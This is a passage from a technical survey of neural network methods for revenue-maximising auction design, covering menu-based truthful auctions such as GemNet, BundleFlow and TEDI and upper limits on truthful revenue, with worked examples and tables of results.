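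The bound is much weaker when there are many types. For two bidders, two items and ten possible values per item, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ allows a loss of 0.2. No method that preserves welfare can do much better in general. Suppose 100 types form a chain in which each could gain $\varepsilon$ by taking the outcome of the type below it. Cutting the second type's payment by $\varepsilon$ removes its gain but raises the third type's gain to $2\varepsilon$, so the third type's payment must be cut by $2\varepsilon$, and so on up the chain. The average cut across the 100 types is $49.5\varepsilon$.

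Conitzer and colleagues apply the method to RegretNet when each bidder's types are independent and equally likely, in which case expected regret is enough for the same bound. Continuous values would first need rounding to a grid, and a finer grid weakens the guarantee.

When types are not equally likely, small expected regret is provably not enough to make an auction exactly truthful with little revenue loss if the seller must also preserve welfare and individual rationality. In the counterexample, a very rare type pays a high price but could get an outcome it likes nearly as much for almost nothing, so its regret is huge. Removing this regret starts a chain of payment cuts that reaches half of all bidders and eliminates nearly all revenue. A seller interested only in revenue could instead withdraw the cheap outcome and lose almost nothing, so the impossibility result does not contradict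 the revenue bounds for discounts and surrogate matching.

Independence between bidders also matters. In another of their examples, two bidders each want one of two items, and only bidder 1 knows which is better. An auction that asks bidder 1 which item is better and sells that item to bidder 2 earns revenue of 3, and bidder 1 can gain only $\varepsilon$ by lying. Every BIC auction loses about 0.5 of this revenue, whether or not it preserves welfare.

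### The missing conversion to DSIC

None of these methods produces a DSIC auction when there are several bidders, and for some starting auctions no method could do so without losing revenue. Conitzer and colleagues use Yao's example of two bidders and two items, where every value is equally likely to be 1 or 2. A BIC auction earns 3.1875 in this example, while the best DSIC auction earns 3.125. So an auction in which bidders gain little from misreporting, on average over their rivals' values, cannot always be converted to a DSIC auction with negligible revenue loss.

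RegretNet meets a stronger condition, because its regret is small even when bidders know the rival bids. Conitzer and colleagues list converting an auction with small expected regret into a DSIC one as an open problem, even if the seller accepts a loss of welfare. Wang and colleagues knew of no such result in 2024. Daskalakis and Weinberg also had none for the easier case where regret is small at every profile.

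On a fixed grid of values, maximising revenue minus a large enough finite penalty on regret gives the same optimal value as requiring DSIC. An auction with expected regret $\varepsilon$ therefore earns at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ more than the best DSIC auction. But this constant can grow as the grid becomes finer, and finding the DSIC auction could mean solving the enormous linear program that neural networks were meant to avoid. Researchers still lack a practical way to convert a trained auction for continuous values into a DSIC one with a revenue loss that shrinks with regret at a known rate, whatever the distribution.

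No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have supplied such a procedure or ruled it out. *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers* (2026) makes one buyer at a time truthful by randomly relabelling that buyer's bids and recalculating its payments, which leaves the other buyers' incentives unchanged. But it uses allocations averaged over the other buyers, so it too is Bayesian. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (2026) explains why an auction's regret may not indicate how much the auction must change to become truthful. A mechanism that lets bidders gain a lot by misreporting can become exactly DSIC when a single price is corrected. Conversely, an allocation rule can be nearly truthful for each bidder but differ greatly from every rule that a truthful auction could use.

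### Is BIC an acceptable target?

With one bidder there are no rivals to average over, so BIC and DSIC are the same. With several, BIC auctions can earn more revenue than DSIC ones, by 2% in Yao's example. *An n-to-1 Bidder Reduction for Multi-item Auctions and its Applications* (2014) shows that with additive bidders and independent values, the best DSIC revenue is at least a constant fraction of the best BIC revenue. *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* (2018) proves that DSIC auctions without lotteries are enough for such a guarantee. Both guarantees still allow a substantial loss of revenue.

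A BIC auction may raise more revenue, but the seller has to rely on bidders' beliefs. Truthful bidding is best only for a bidder who expects its rivals to be truthful and agrees with the seller about the distribution of their values. The earlier auction, where the higher of two bidders pays half its own bid, is BIC for values uniform between 0 and 1. A bidder with value 0.8 who believes in that distribution expects a utility of 0.32 from bidding truthfully. If it instead believes that its rival's value is uniform between 0 and 0.5, it expects 0.4 from bidding truthfully but 0.55 from bidding 0.5, which would be enough to win every time. In a second-price auction, it would bid 0.8 under either belief.

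A bidder that misreports because it disagrees about the distribution can also distort its rivals' incentives, since they no longer face the reports that the seller used to calculate those incentives. In surrogate matching, this makes the values in the preliminary auction wrong for every other bidder. The same happens if the seller has misjudged the distribution, even if all the bidders know the correct one.

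Converting an auction to BIC can increase the regret that RegretNet is trained to reduce. Surrogate matching may assign a bidder a surrogate whose outcome is good for the bidder on average but bad against the actual rival bids, so a bidder who learns those bids could gain more from misreporting than before the conversion.

BIC is therefore a reasonable target when the seller has good data on a stable population of bidders who cannot see one another's bids and have no better information about the market than the seller does. It is a poor substitute for DSIC when the seller wants truthfulness so that bidders don't have to think about their rivals.

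## Can each bidder be given a menu without selling an item twice?

Yes, if the prices on each menu respond to the rival bids in the right way. GemNet, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a separate menu for every bidder. Truthfulness is built in, as in RochetNet, because no bidder can influence its own menu. During training, the bidders' favourite options may together use more of an item than exists, but the loss penalises this. After training, a series of optimisation programs changes the menu prices until such clashes are impossible, so the finished auction is exactly truthful and never sells an item twice.

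### Every truthful auction is a set of menus

In 1979 the economist Peter Hammond characterised truthful mechanisms in terms of menus. As *BundleFlow* restates the result, a menu-based auction is truthful exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. A bidder's menu does not depend on its own bid, although it may depend on the rival bids.
2. The bidder gets the option that is best for it according to its bid.

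The two conditions make an auction truthful for the same reason that RochetNet is truthful, with the rival bids held fixed. Every truthful auction also has this form. For fixed rival bids, the list of allocations and payments that a bidder could obtain by some report does not depend on what the bidder actually reports. Two reports that lead to the same allocation must also lead to the same payment, because otherwise a bidder facing the higher payment would send the other report. *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (2026) uses this step to recover a price list from a truthful mechanism. Because the auction is truthful, each bidder gets its favourite option on the list. If the list lacks the option of receiving nothing and paying nothing, the seller can add it without changing anyone's choice, since individual rationality means that no bidder prefers it to its current outcome.

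Suppose A bids 10 and B bids 6 in a second-price auction. A's menu offers the item for 6 and B's offers it for 10, so only A accepts. To avoid selling the item twice, the seller needs menus that lead at most one bidder to accept at every combination of bids, a requirement called menu compatibility. Affine maximizer auctions meet it by choosing the whole allocation jointly, but they exclude some truthful auctions that a search over all compatible menus would include.

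### Why the seller cannot scale back clashing choices

Suppose two bidders each want at most one item, and both menus offer either of two items for 0.50. Bidder A values the items at 0.90 and 0.85, so it prefers item 1, which gives it a utility of 0.40, to item 2, which gives it 0.35. Bidder B also chooses item 1. The seller could halve both allocations and both prices, leaving A with a 50% chance of item 1 for 0.25 and a utility of 0.20. But then A could exaggerate its value for item 2 and get that item for certain, with a utility of 0.35.

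Scaling back violates Hammond's second condition here, because A no longer gets the best option available to it. It can also violate the first, as in the discounted second-price auction described earlier.

The seller can avoid both problems by charging A 0.60 for item 1 whenever B makes this bid. A's utility from item 1 then falls to 0.30, and A truthfully chooses item 2. The price depends only on B's bid, so A still has no reason to misreport.

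But the same menu must work for every pair of values A might have. If A's values were 0.95 and 0.40, it would still choose item 1 at a price of 0.60. The seller would have to raise this price further, or raise the price of item 1 on the menu B gets when A bids those values. Each price change affects many value profiles at once, so the seller has to work out the prices together.

### Training the menus

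GemNet's networks produce a menu for each bidder using only the other bidders' bids. Each option consists of a probability of receiving each item and a price, and a bidder can always choose to receive nothing and pay nothing. As in RochetNet, training replaces the bidder's exact choice with a softmax, but the finished auction uses the exact one.

Let $x_{ij}(v)$ be the probability of item $j$ in the option that bidder $i$ chooses at profile $v$, and $p_i(v)$ the price of that option. In simplified form, training minimises the average of

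$$-\sum_i p_i(v) + \lambda\sum_j \max\Big\{0,\; \sum_i x_{ij}(v) - 1\Big\}.$$

The first term is the negative of revenue. The second is positive only when the bidders' choices add up to more than the whole of some item.

Without the second term, the program would design each menu as if the other bidders did not exist. With one item and two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, it would offer each bidder the item at a price of 1/2. The calculated revenue would be 1/2, compared with 5/12 for Myerson's optimal auction, but a quarter of the time both bidders would buy the same item.

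Over-allocation, like the bidders' losses in CA-AMA, can be computed directly from the outcome, so this penalty needs no search for misreports. But a small average over-allocation is not good enough, because a seller can never deliver one item to two people.

### Repairing the prices on a grid

Suppose two bidders again have values uniform between 0 and 1, and training has set each bidder's price at 90% of the rival's bid. Both want the item whenever the lower value is more than 90% of the higher one, which happens 10% of the time. The calculated revenue is 0.36, above the second-price auction's 0.333 only because it counts payments from both bidders when just one can get the item. With one item, this overselling can be very simple to repair.

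The seller can repair the menus by dividing the range of values into ten cells of width 0.1. Bidder 1's price is the top of the cell that contains bidder 2's bid, and bidder 2's price is the bottom of the cell that contains bidder 1's bid. With bids of 0.83 and 0.76, both prices are 0.80 and only bidder 1 buys. With bids of 0.83 and 0.87, bidder 1's price is 0.90 and bidder 2's is 0.80, so only bidder 2 buys. In general, bidder 1 buys if its value is in a higher cell than bidder 2's, and bidder 2 buys otherwise, so the item is always sold exactly once. The auction is truthful because neither bidder can affect its own price. It earns 0.330, 1% less than the second-price auction.

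GemNet extends this idea to menus with many options. It places a grid over the bidders' values and solves mixed-integer linear programs for the price changes. These programs also use binary (0 or 1) variables to represent which option they select for a bidder.

Consider bidder 1 at one grid profile. Let $u_k$ be its utility from option $k$ at the trained price, $\delta_k$ the increase in that price, and $y_k$ a binary variable that equals 1 if the program selects $k$. For every option $\ell$ that would clash with bidder 2's choice, a constraint of the following kind keeps bidder 1 away from $\ell$:

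$$u_k - \delta_k \;\ge\; u_\ell - \delta_\ell + s - M(1 - y_k).$$

If $y_k = 1$, option $k$ must be better than $\ell$ by at least a safety margin $s$. If $y_k = 0$, the large constant $M$ ensures that the constraint has no effect. A solution always exists, because the program can raise prices until a bidder prefers to get nothing. But it keeps price changes small, and makes none if the trained menus are already compatible.

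### Why the repair works between grid points

A bidder's values will almost never lie on the grid, so the safety margin must rule out clashes at all values between grid points. With two bidders, $m$ items and a grid with spacing $\Delta$, every value is within $\Delta/2$ of a grid value. Each price change applies throughout the cell around its grid point.

The proof also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how quickly the networks' outputs can change. If no rival bid moves by more than $d$, no option's utility may change by more than $Ld$. The proof then has three steps:

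1. **Move bidder 1's values from the grid point to their true position.** For each item, the probabilities in two options differ by at most 1. The utility gap between the options therefore changes by at most $m\Delta/2$.
2. **Move bidder 2's values in the same way.** This can change bidder 1's utility from each option by at most $L\Delta/2$, so it can change the gap between two options by at most $L\Delta$.
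3. **Add the two changes.** An option that trails the best one by more than

$$s = \Big(\frac{m}{2} + L\Big)\Delta$$

at the grid profile cannot become bidder 1's favourite anywhere in the cell. The same holds for bidder 2.

A bidder's contenders are the options within $s$ of that bidder's best one. The repaired prices must make every contender of bidder 1 compatible with every contender of bidder 2. Whatever the bidders' true values are, their favourite options are both contenders at the nearest grid profile, so the two options together never use more of an item than exists. If the probabilities in an option also vary within a cell, the contenders must leave enough of each item unsold at the grid profile to cover the variation.

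With two items, a spacing of 0.01 and $L = 3$, the margin is 0.04. The proof also works for more bidders, but then every combination of their contenders must be compatible.

Truthfulness does not depend on any of these calculations, because the prices on bidder 1's menu depend only on bidder 2's bids. If the seller used too small a value for $L$, bidders would still have no reason to misreport, but the seller might owe the same item to two bidders.

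### Computing cost and revenue

The programs would be far too large if they had a binary variable for every option at every grid point. Wang and colleagues cut the number of binary variables per program from 548,866 to 28 by using an adaptive grid, which places points where they are most needed, and by skipping options that did not need checking. The training penalty also helps because menus that rarely clash need few repairs.

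The table compares the revenue of GemNet with that of AMenuNet, the affine maximizer network by Duan and colleagues.

| Auction | AMenuNet | GemNet | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items, uniform values | 0.8628 | 0.878 | 1.8% |
| 3 bidders, 5 items | 2.8005 | 3.1237 | 11.5% |

GemNet and AMenuNet are both exactly truthful, so violations cannot explain the difference in revenue. In the smaller auction, GemNet also matches the 0.878 that Dütting and colleagues reported for RegretNet, but with no regret. The comparison with AMenuNet does not show how close GemNet is to the optimum. That requires an upper limit on truthful revenue, such as the certificates of Jiang and colleagues.

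Kong and colleagues argue that hard-wired structure often reduces what a network can express and how much revenue it earns. This is true of affine maximizers but not, in principle, of menus, because every truthful auction can be described as a set of menus. GemNet can still lose revenue because its menus have a limited number of options, training may not find the best ones, and the repair moves prices away from their trained levels.

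### The limits of the repair

The grid grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. If each bidder's value for each item can take ten levels, two bidders and two items give 10,000 profiles, while three bidders and five items give $10^{15}$. A coarser grid has fewer profiles but needs a larger safety margin, which forces larger price changes. An adaptive grid eases this trade-off but does not remove the exponential growth.

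The guarantee also needs a valid upper bound on $L$, and the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute. Multiplying the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs gives a valid bound, but it can be very loose. If each of four layers can triple a difference, the bound is $3^4 = 81$, even if the true constant is only 3. In the example with two items and a spacing of 0.01, this would raise the safety margin from 0.04 to 0.82, which is more than a typical price for one item. Measuring the network's slope at sample points gives a smaller number, but only a lower bound on $L$, just as a search gives only a lower bound on regret.

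A seller could avoid estimating $L$ by rounding each rival bid to the nearest grid value before it enters the network. Each menu would then stay constant within a cell, and the margin would shrink to $m\Delta/2$. The one-item repair uses this rounding. But prices can then respond to competition only in steps, which may reduce revenue if the grid is coarse.

Finally, GemNet covers only additive and unit-demand bidders. Its options give a probability for each item, which does not determine what an option is worth to a bidder who values a bundle differently from the sum of its parts.

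### Menus of bundles

Suppose a bidder values two items at 1 as a pair but at 0 separately. An option that includes each item with probability 1/2 is worth 1/2 to the bidder if the items always come together, and nothing if the bidder always gets exactly one. Drawing the items independently would make the option worth 1/4, but independent draws cannot produce a coin toss that gives either items 1 and 2 together or item 3 alone. Storing a probability for every bundle would remove the ambiguity, but the number of bundles doubles with each extra item.

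*BundleFlow* stores each option more compactly, as a few starting points with weights. A learned flow moves each starting point through a space with one dimension per item, until every coordinate is close to 0 or 1. Rounding the coordinates gives a bundle, and the weights determine how likely each bundle is. The program first trains the flow so that its endpoints are bundles, then freezes it and adjusts each option's starting points, weights and price to raise revenue. Moving a starting point can change which bundle it leads to, so training can search among bundles without listing them all.

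An option with $D$ starting points contains at most $D$ bundles, so the program can calculate exactly what the option is worth to the bidder. If the program estimated this value from random samples, it might give the bidder its second-best option, and the bidder could then gain by misreporting. BundleFlow calculates the values exactly and always chooses the best option, so it meets both of Hammond's conditions.

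Its tests used one bidder and a standard generator of combinatorial auction problems. Cutting $D$ from 2 to 1, so that each option was a single fixed bundle, lowered revenue by up to 52.7%, which suggests the lotteries were important. A version of RochetNet that draws items independently needed 3.6 to 9.5 times as many training iterations and earned less.

With one bidder, no choices can clash, so BundleFlow needs no repair. The paper outlines an extension to several bidders that feeds rival bids into the flow and price networks and adds GemNet's over-allocation penalty. The main obstacle is the repair, because its grid would need a dimension for each bundle a bidder can value. Ten items form 1,023 non-empty bundles, so even two grid values per bundle would give $2^{1023}$ possible valuations for each bidder. BundleFlow is exactly truthful for one bidder, but no one has yet shown how to guarantee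 compatible menus for several.

Bidders' valuations may have a simpler structure that would make menus easier to repair. *Bundling Complements* (2026), a theoretical study of one buyer who values items more together, describes each menu by a convex function with one input per bundle, much like Rochet's function for individual items. The buyer's type determines all the bundle values, so the possible valuations form a lower-dimensional surface in the space of bundle values. If a few parameters were enough to describe each bidder, a repair program could place its grid over those parameters instead of over every possible set of bundle values.

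*Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) handles incompatible awards, such as two overlapping bundles, inside the network. It builds a graph that connects every incompatible pair and uses a normalisation layer to keep the allocation within the available supply. Such a layer can guarantee feasibility, but it does not by itself make an auction truthful. The method takes a bid for every bundle, so its input also grows exponentially with the number of items.

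### Price functions instead of lists

A menu can need many options even when the best auction is simple. Suppose one buyer values each of ten items at either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Selling each item separately for 1 earns 5 on average, which is optimal because it equals the buyer's full expected value. But a menu that lists every set of items the buyer might purchase needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ options.

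*Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a function that prices every possible allocation. In this example, the optimal price function is the sum of the ten allocation probabilities. The paper's method, TEDI, earned 4.91 in a test of this case, while a network that lists its options earned 4.06.

With several bidders, the price function $p_i(x_i; b_{-i})$ also depends on the rival bids, and bidder $i$ receives the allocation that maximises

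$$v_i\cdot x_i - p_i(x_i; b_{-i}).$$

This satisfies Hammond's conditions, so every mechanism that TEDI can represent is truthful. The network also subtracts the price it would assign to an empty allocation, so a bidder can always choose to receive nothing and pay nothing.

TEDI's price functions are convex in the bidder's own allocation, which excludes no truthful mechanism. If a lottery cost more than a mixture of other options with the same item probabilities, no bidder would choose it, so lowering its price to that of the mixture would give no bidder a better option. Convexity also makes every local maximum of a bidder's utility a global one, so standard methods can find the bidder's best allocation to within a small numerical error. RochetNet avoids this error because it can compare every option on its list directly.

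TEDI guarantees that the price function is convex by combining maxima of linear functions with positive weights. Separate networks generate these weights from the rival bids. An ordinary network without this structure earned nothing in most of Ma and colleagues' tests.

Training needs a new method because a softmax cannot list infinitely many allocations. TEDI instead samples allocations by taking gradient steps towards higher utility and adding random noise. If $R$ is the seller's profit, $u_i$ is bidder $i$'s utility and $\beta$ controls how closely the samples follow the bidders' best choices, the gradient with respect to the network's weights $\theta$ is

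$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta R] + \mathrm{Cov}\Big(R,\; \nabla_\theta \sum_i \beta u_i\Big).$$

The first term measures how a price change affects profit if the bidders' choices stay the same. The covariance measures how the price change affects profit by changing those choices, an effect that RochetNet captures with its softmax.

TEDI keeps truthfulness and individual rationality but drops the limit on supply. Each bidder chooses independently from its price function, so the seller must be able to deliver any combination of their choices. This works for digital goods, which the seller can copy. In the 2026 conference version, Ma and colleagues state that TEDI cannot be applied directly to auctions with one unit of each item.

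They tested it on goods that cost the seller something to produce or copy. The table shows the seller's average profit with three bidders, values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a cost of 1 to produce each good and no cost for further copies. GemNet and Lottery AMA are adapted to this problem, and GemNet needs no repair here because every combination of bidders' choices is feasible.

| Goods | TEDI | GemNet, adapted | Lottery AMA, adapted | Best separate sales |
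|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.268 | 0.275 | 0.221 | 0.260 |
| 10 | 1.729 | 1.481 | 1.205 | 1.302 |
| 20 | 3.844 | 2.533 | 2.519 | 2.602 |
| 30 | 5.877 | 5.202 | 5.129 | 3.906 |

GemNet did slightly better with two goods, but TEDI did better with ten or more. TEDI did not always find the best mechanism. With ten goods that each bidder valued at either 0 or 1, it earned 5.81, less than the 6.25 from selling them separately. The adapted GemNet's lower profit reflects training difficulties as well as its use of a list. Ma and colleagues report that it sometimes earned nothing and that they retrained it from new random starting values until its profit was positive.

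The 2025 version suggests treating over-allocation as a cost to the seller. It tests a related case in which one buyer purchases ten goods from three sellers. The buyer values each good at 1 however many copies it gets, so it can buy the same good twice, but the second copy wastes money. TEDI gave the buyer an average profit of 5.51, compared with 5.31 for the best separate purchases and 5.13 for the adapted GemNet. For a seller with only one copy of an item, a high enough cost could make over-allocation rare, but TEDI has no equivalent of GemNet's repair to rule it out.

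*MenuNet* (2026), which is unrelated to the auction network of the same name by Shen and colleagues, uses menus outside auctions to match participants in markets with flexible quotas. Its menus guarantee truthfulness by construction, whereas an earlier neural method for matching relied on a regret penalty.

For auctions with limited supply, Ma's *Learning Revenue-Maximizing Auctions with Neural Affine Maximizer* uses a neural network as a continuous boost function for an affine maximizer. The network assigns a boost to every possible allocation, instead of only to those on a finite list. The auction chooses one allocation for all bidders jointly, so it can be exactly truthful and feasible without a repair step. It is less general than GemNet, because even a perfectly trained boost function can produce only affine maximizers.

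## How much of the reported revenue comes from the violations?

If an auction's reported revenue is higher than any truthful auction can earn, the excess must come from violations of truthfulness. Calculating the excess requires knowing the best truthful revenue, or at least an upper limit on it. With one bidder, the best truthful revenue is often known, and some penalty-trained networks exceed it by 4% or more. For several bidders with continuous values, Jiang, Parkes and Wang computed the first upper limits in June 2026. With two bidders and two items with uniform values, the limit is 0.892. The highest revenue reported for a penalty-trained auction is 0.908, so at least 0.016 of it comes from violations.

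### One bidder: a direct comparison

The best truthful auction for one bidder and two items with uniform values earns 0.549. The table compares this revenue with that of the original RegretNet and the networks Ivanov and colleagues trained with two regret budgets.

| Network | Regret budget | Revenue | Reported regret | Compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet, original | None | 0.554 | below 0.001 | +0.9% |
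| RegretNet | 0.001 | 0.572 | 0.00070 | +4.2% |
| EquivariantNet | 0.001 | 0.586 | 0.00065 | +6.7% |
| RegretFormer | 0.001 | 0.571 | 0.00075 | +4.0% |
| RegretNet | 0.0001 | 0.551 | 0.00007 | +0.3% |
| EquivariantNet | 0.0001 | 0.548 | 0.00013 | −0.2% |
| RegretFormer | 0.0001 | 0.556 | 0.00014 | +1.2% |

With the looser budget, all three networks had a reported regret below 0.001, yet their revenue was 4% to 7% too high. The tighter budget removed most of the excess. The remaining excess was at most about one standard deviation of the results (0.006).

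The conversion theorem that Rahme and colleagues used for ALGnet explains how such a small regret can go with so much extra revenue. For revenue $P$ and regret $R$, the converted auction earns at least $(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{R})^2$, which cannot exceed 0.549. Therefore

$$P \;\le\; \big(\sqrt{0.549}+\sqrt{R}\big)^2.$$

For a regret of 0.001, the right side is 0.597, so the theorem allows up to 0.048 of extra revenue, or 48 times the regret. At EquivariantNet's reported regret, the ceiling is 0.588, and its revenue came close to that. Its true regret was probably higher than reported, because Ivanov and colleagues found a regret of 0.0013 when they tested it with misreports designed for RegretFormer.

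### An upper limit on truthful revenue

No such theorem is known for several bidders, and the optimum for two bidders and two items with values between 0 and 1 is still unknown. Okada and Mikami solved this case only for a seller who must sell both items, and the most that seller can earn is 637/810, or about 0.786. Jiang and colleagues instead looked for an upper limit on the revenue of any truthful auction.

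Their method starts from the linear program for a grid of values. For a single bidder, type $v$ (a full list of values) has probability $f(v)$, receives item $j$ with probability $g_j(v)$ and pays $p(v)$. In a truthful auction, type $v$ does at least as well by telling the truth as by reporting $v'$:

$$\big[v\cdot g(v) - p(v)\big] - \big[v\cdot g(v') - p(v')\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

Now multiply each of these differences by a number $\lambda(v,v') \ge 0$, called a multiplier, and add them all to the expected revenue. Since no difference is negative in a truthful auction, the total is at least as large as the revenue. The multipliers can be chosen so that all the payments cancel. This happens when, for every type,

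$$\sum_{v'} \lambda(v,v') \;=\; f(v) + \sum_{v'} \lambda(v',v).$$

This condition is called flow conservation. We can think of $\lambda(v,v')$ as the amount of fluid flowing from type $v$ to type $v'$. Each type receives $f(v)$ from outside plus the flow from other types, and all of it must flow out again, either to other types or to an exit that represents not taking part. If the flow doesn't balance at some type, changing that type's payment can make the total infinitely large, which makes the limit useless.

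Once the payments have cancelled, only the allocation is left. The total equals the average value of what the auction hands out, with each value replaced by a virtual value:

$$\Phi_j(v) = v_j - \frac{1}{f(v)}\sum_{v'} \lambda(v',v)\,(v'_j - v_j).$$

As in Myerson's formula, the subtracted term reflects what the seller gives up to stop other types from imitating $v$. No allocation does better than allocating exactly the items with positive virtual values, so the average of these positive virtual values is an upper limit on truthful revenue.

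In the earlier example, one buyer values each of two items at 1 or 2, and the four types are equally likely. Let (2, 2) send 1/8 to each of (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let each of those send 1/4 to (1, 1). The rest goes to the exit.

| Type | Flow from other types | Virtual value of item 1 | Virtual value of item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 1/8 | 2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 2) | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2 |
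| (1, 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The positive virtual values add up to 4, 2.5, 2.5 and 0 for the four types. Their average, 2.25, is the most any truthful auction can earn, and selling the items as a pair for 3 earns exactly that. A worse choice of flow still gives a valid limit, but a higher one. If all the flow from each type went straight to the exit, the virtual values would equal the true values and the limit would be 3.

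With several bidders, there is a separate flow for each bidder and each set of rival bids. Each item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value for it, if that is positive, which gives the limit

$$\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\sum_j \max\big\{0,\; \max_i \Phi_{ij}(v)\big\}\Big].$$

On a grid, the best choice of multipliers brings this limit down to exactly the optimal DSIC revenue.

### A network that cannot give an invalid limit

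With two bidders, two items and 50 possible values per item, each bidder has 2,500 types and about 15.6 billion multipliers. Jiang and colleagues therefore generate the multipliers with a neural network. If the network produced them directly, small errors would break flow conservation and invalidate the limit.

Their network instead takes the rival bids and decides what share of its flow each type sends to every other type and to the exit. A softmax makes these shares add up to 1. In the example, (2, 1) sends two thirds of its flow to (1, 1) and one third to the exit. Let $\Pi$ be the table of shares sent between types, $\nu$ the list of inflows from outside and $\mu$ the total flow through each type. The program finds $\mu$ by solving

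$$\mu = \nu + \Pi^{\top}\mu, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu = (I-\Pi^{\top})^{-1}\nu,$$

and multiplies each type's total by its shares to get the multipliers. The program makes every type send at least a tiny share to the exit, so no flow can circulate forever and the equation always has a solution. This structure is known as an absorbing Markov chain.

The resulting flow balances whatever the network's weights, apart from rounding errors, so even an untrained network gives a valid limit and training only has to lower it. RochetNet also has its constraint built in, but poor training makes it earn too little, whereas poor training here leaves the limit too high. Training uses random samples of value profiles, but the final limit is calculated over the whole grid, so it has no sampling error.

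### From the grid to continuous values

The grid rounds each value up to the next grid value, which overstates how much bidders value the items. With ten grid values per item, a truthful auction for two bidders and two items can earn 1.021 on the grid, far more than it could with the real values.

Jiang and colleagues correct for this with a step they call lifting. It copies the flow between two grid types to all the values they represent, connecting points in the same relative position within their cells. Connected points differ by the same amount as the grid types, so the subtracted term in the virtual value doesn't change. If a bidder's true value for an item is 0.03 below the grid value, the virtual value for that item is also 0.03 lower. The argument requires a uniform distribution, because the points in every cell must be equally likely.

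For example, suppose one bidder's value for a single item is uniform between 0 and 1, and the grid has ten values. If each type sends all its flow to the next lower type, the limit on the grid is 0.30. Lifting reduces it to 0.275, which is still above the true optimum of 0.25. With 50 grid values, the lifted limit is 0.255.

The next table gives the results for two bidders and two items. The linear program can be solved only on the coarser grids, where it confirms that the network's limit is nearly exact.

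| Grid values per item | Exact optimum on the grid | Network's limit on the grid | Limit for continuous values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 1.186 |
| 10 | 1.0212 | 1.0234 | 0.944 |
| 25 | Too large to solve | 0.943 | 0.912 |
| 50 | Too large to solve | 0.908 | 0.892 |

### What the limits rule out

For two bidders and two items, Jiang and colleagues compare the upper limit of 0.892 on truthful revenue with a revenue of 0.876 for GemNet, which is exactly truthful, and 0.908 for an auction trained with a penalty. The best truthful revenue therefore lies between 0.876 and 0.892. The penalty-trained auction's reported revenue exceeds this by 0.016 to 0.032, or 1.8% to 3.5% of the reported revenue.

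The true excess is probably nearer the top of this range, because much of the gap between GemNet and the limit may come from the grid. The limit was still falling when the grid reached 50 values. For one bidder and two items, the same method gave 0.558 with 50 values, which is 1.6% above the known optimum, and 0.552 with 200 values.

The result for three bidders and two items is less clear. The limit is 1.120, GemNet earned 1.079, and the penalty-trained auction earned 1.111 with a reported violation of 0.002. Because 1.111 is below the limit, a truthful auction might be able to earn it, so the limit doesn't show that any of this revenue depends on violations.

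Lifting does not work for other distributions. Jiang and colleagues prove that adding a correction to the grid limit still gives a limit for continuous values, but the correction is large on coarse grids. In the one-item example with ten values, it would be 0.45, more than the optimal revenue. For values from a beta distribution, where low values are more common, they report only the grid limit. With two bidders and two items, this limit is 0.588, compared with revenue of 0.578 for the penalty-trained auction and 0.558 for GemNet, so we cannot tell from it how much revenue comes from violations.

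### Where the 0.908 comes from

Ivanov and colleagues obtained the 0.908 with RegretFormer, but Jiang and colleagues attribute it to RegretNet. Dütting and colleagues, who designed RegretNet, reported 0.878 for this auction, which is below the limit.

In the GemNet paper, Wang and colleagues list a revenue of 0.908 and a violation of 0.00054 under "RegretNet", with a note that their tables give the better result of RegretNet and RegretFormer. Both numbers match RegretFormer's results with a regret budget of 0.001. Jiang and colleagues, the same three researchers, later repeated the figure without the note. Another entry in the same row, 2.437 for two bidders and five items, matches neither network's results. Ivanov and colleagues reported that revenue for EquivariantNet, with the same violation of 0.00146.

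The published results for two bidders and two items are as follows.

| Network | Regret budget | Revenue | Reported regret | Above the limit of 0.892? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet, original | None | 0.878 | below 0.001 | No |
| RegretNet | 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.00055 | No |
| EquivariantNet | 0.001 | 0.878 | 0.00080 | No |
| RegretFormer | 0.001 | 0.908 | 0.00054 | Yes |
| RegretNet | 0.0001 | 0.825 | 0.00005 | No |
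| RegretFormer | 0.0001 | 0.861 | 0.00006 | No |

The limit therefore rules out one combination of network and training budget, not RegretNet in general. RegretFormer's reported regret may also be far too low, since You and colleagues found 28 times as much in a larger auction by using different search settings. RegretFormer's architecture may make misreports harder to find, but the training budget also matters, because the same architecture stayed below the limit with a tighter budget.

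Revenue below the limit can still depend on violations. RegretNet's revenue of 0.889 is higher than GemNet's, and nobody knows whether a truthful auction can earn that much.

Wang and colleagues give GemNet's revenue for this auction as 0.878 in a table but 0.8979 in the text. The higher figure must be wrong, because GemNet is exactly truthful and so cannot earn more than the limit of 0.892. The later figure of 0.876 is also close to the one in the table.

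### A test with a known optimum

Yao's exact solution allows a direct comparison when there are several bidders. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, each bidder values each of two items at 3 with probability 0.3, and at a higher amount otherwise. With two bidders and a high value of 7, the best auction charges 7 for each item. An item sells unless both bidders have the low value for it, so revenue is $2 \times (1-0.3^2) \times 7 = 12.74$.

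| Bidders | High value | Truthful optimum | Penalty-trained revenue | Difference | Reported violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 12.7400 | 12.8052 | +0.0652 | 0.0095 |
| 2 | 5 | 9.1504 | 9.1738 | +0.0234 | 0.0085 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4774 | 7.5017 | +0.0243 | 0.0055 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.7221 | 6.6799 | −0.0422 | 0.0094 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.8309 | 7.8370 | +0.0061 | 0.0383 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.9840 | 7.9980 | +0.0140 | 0.0396 |
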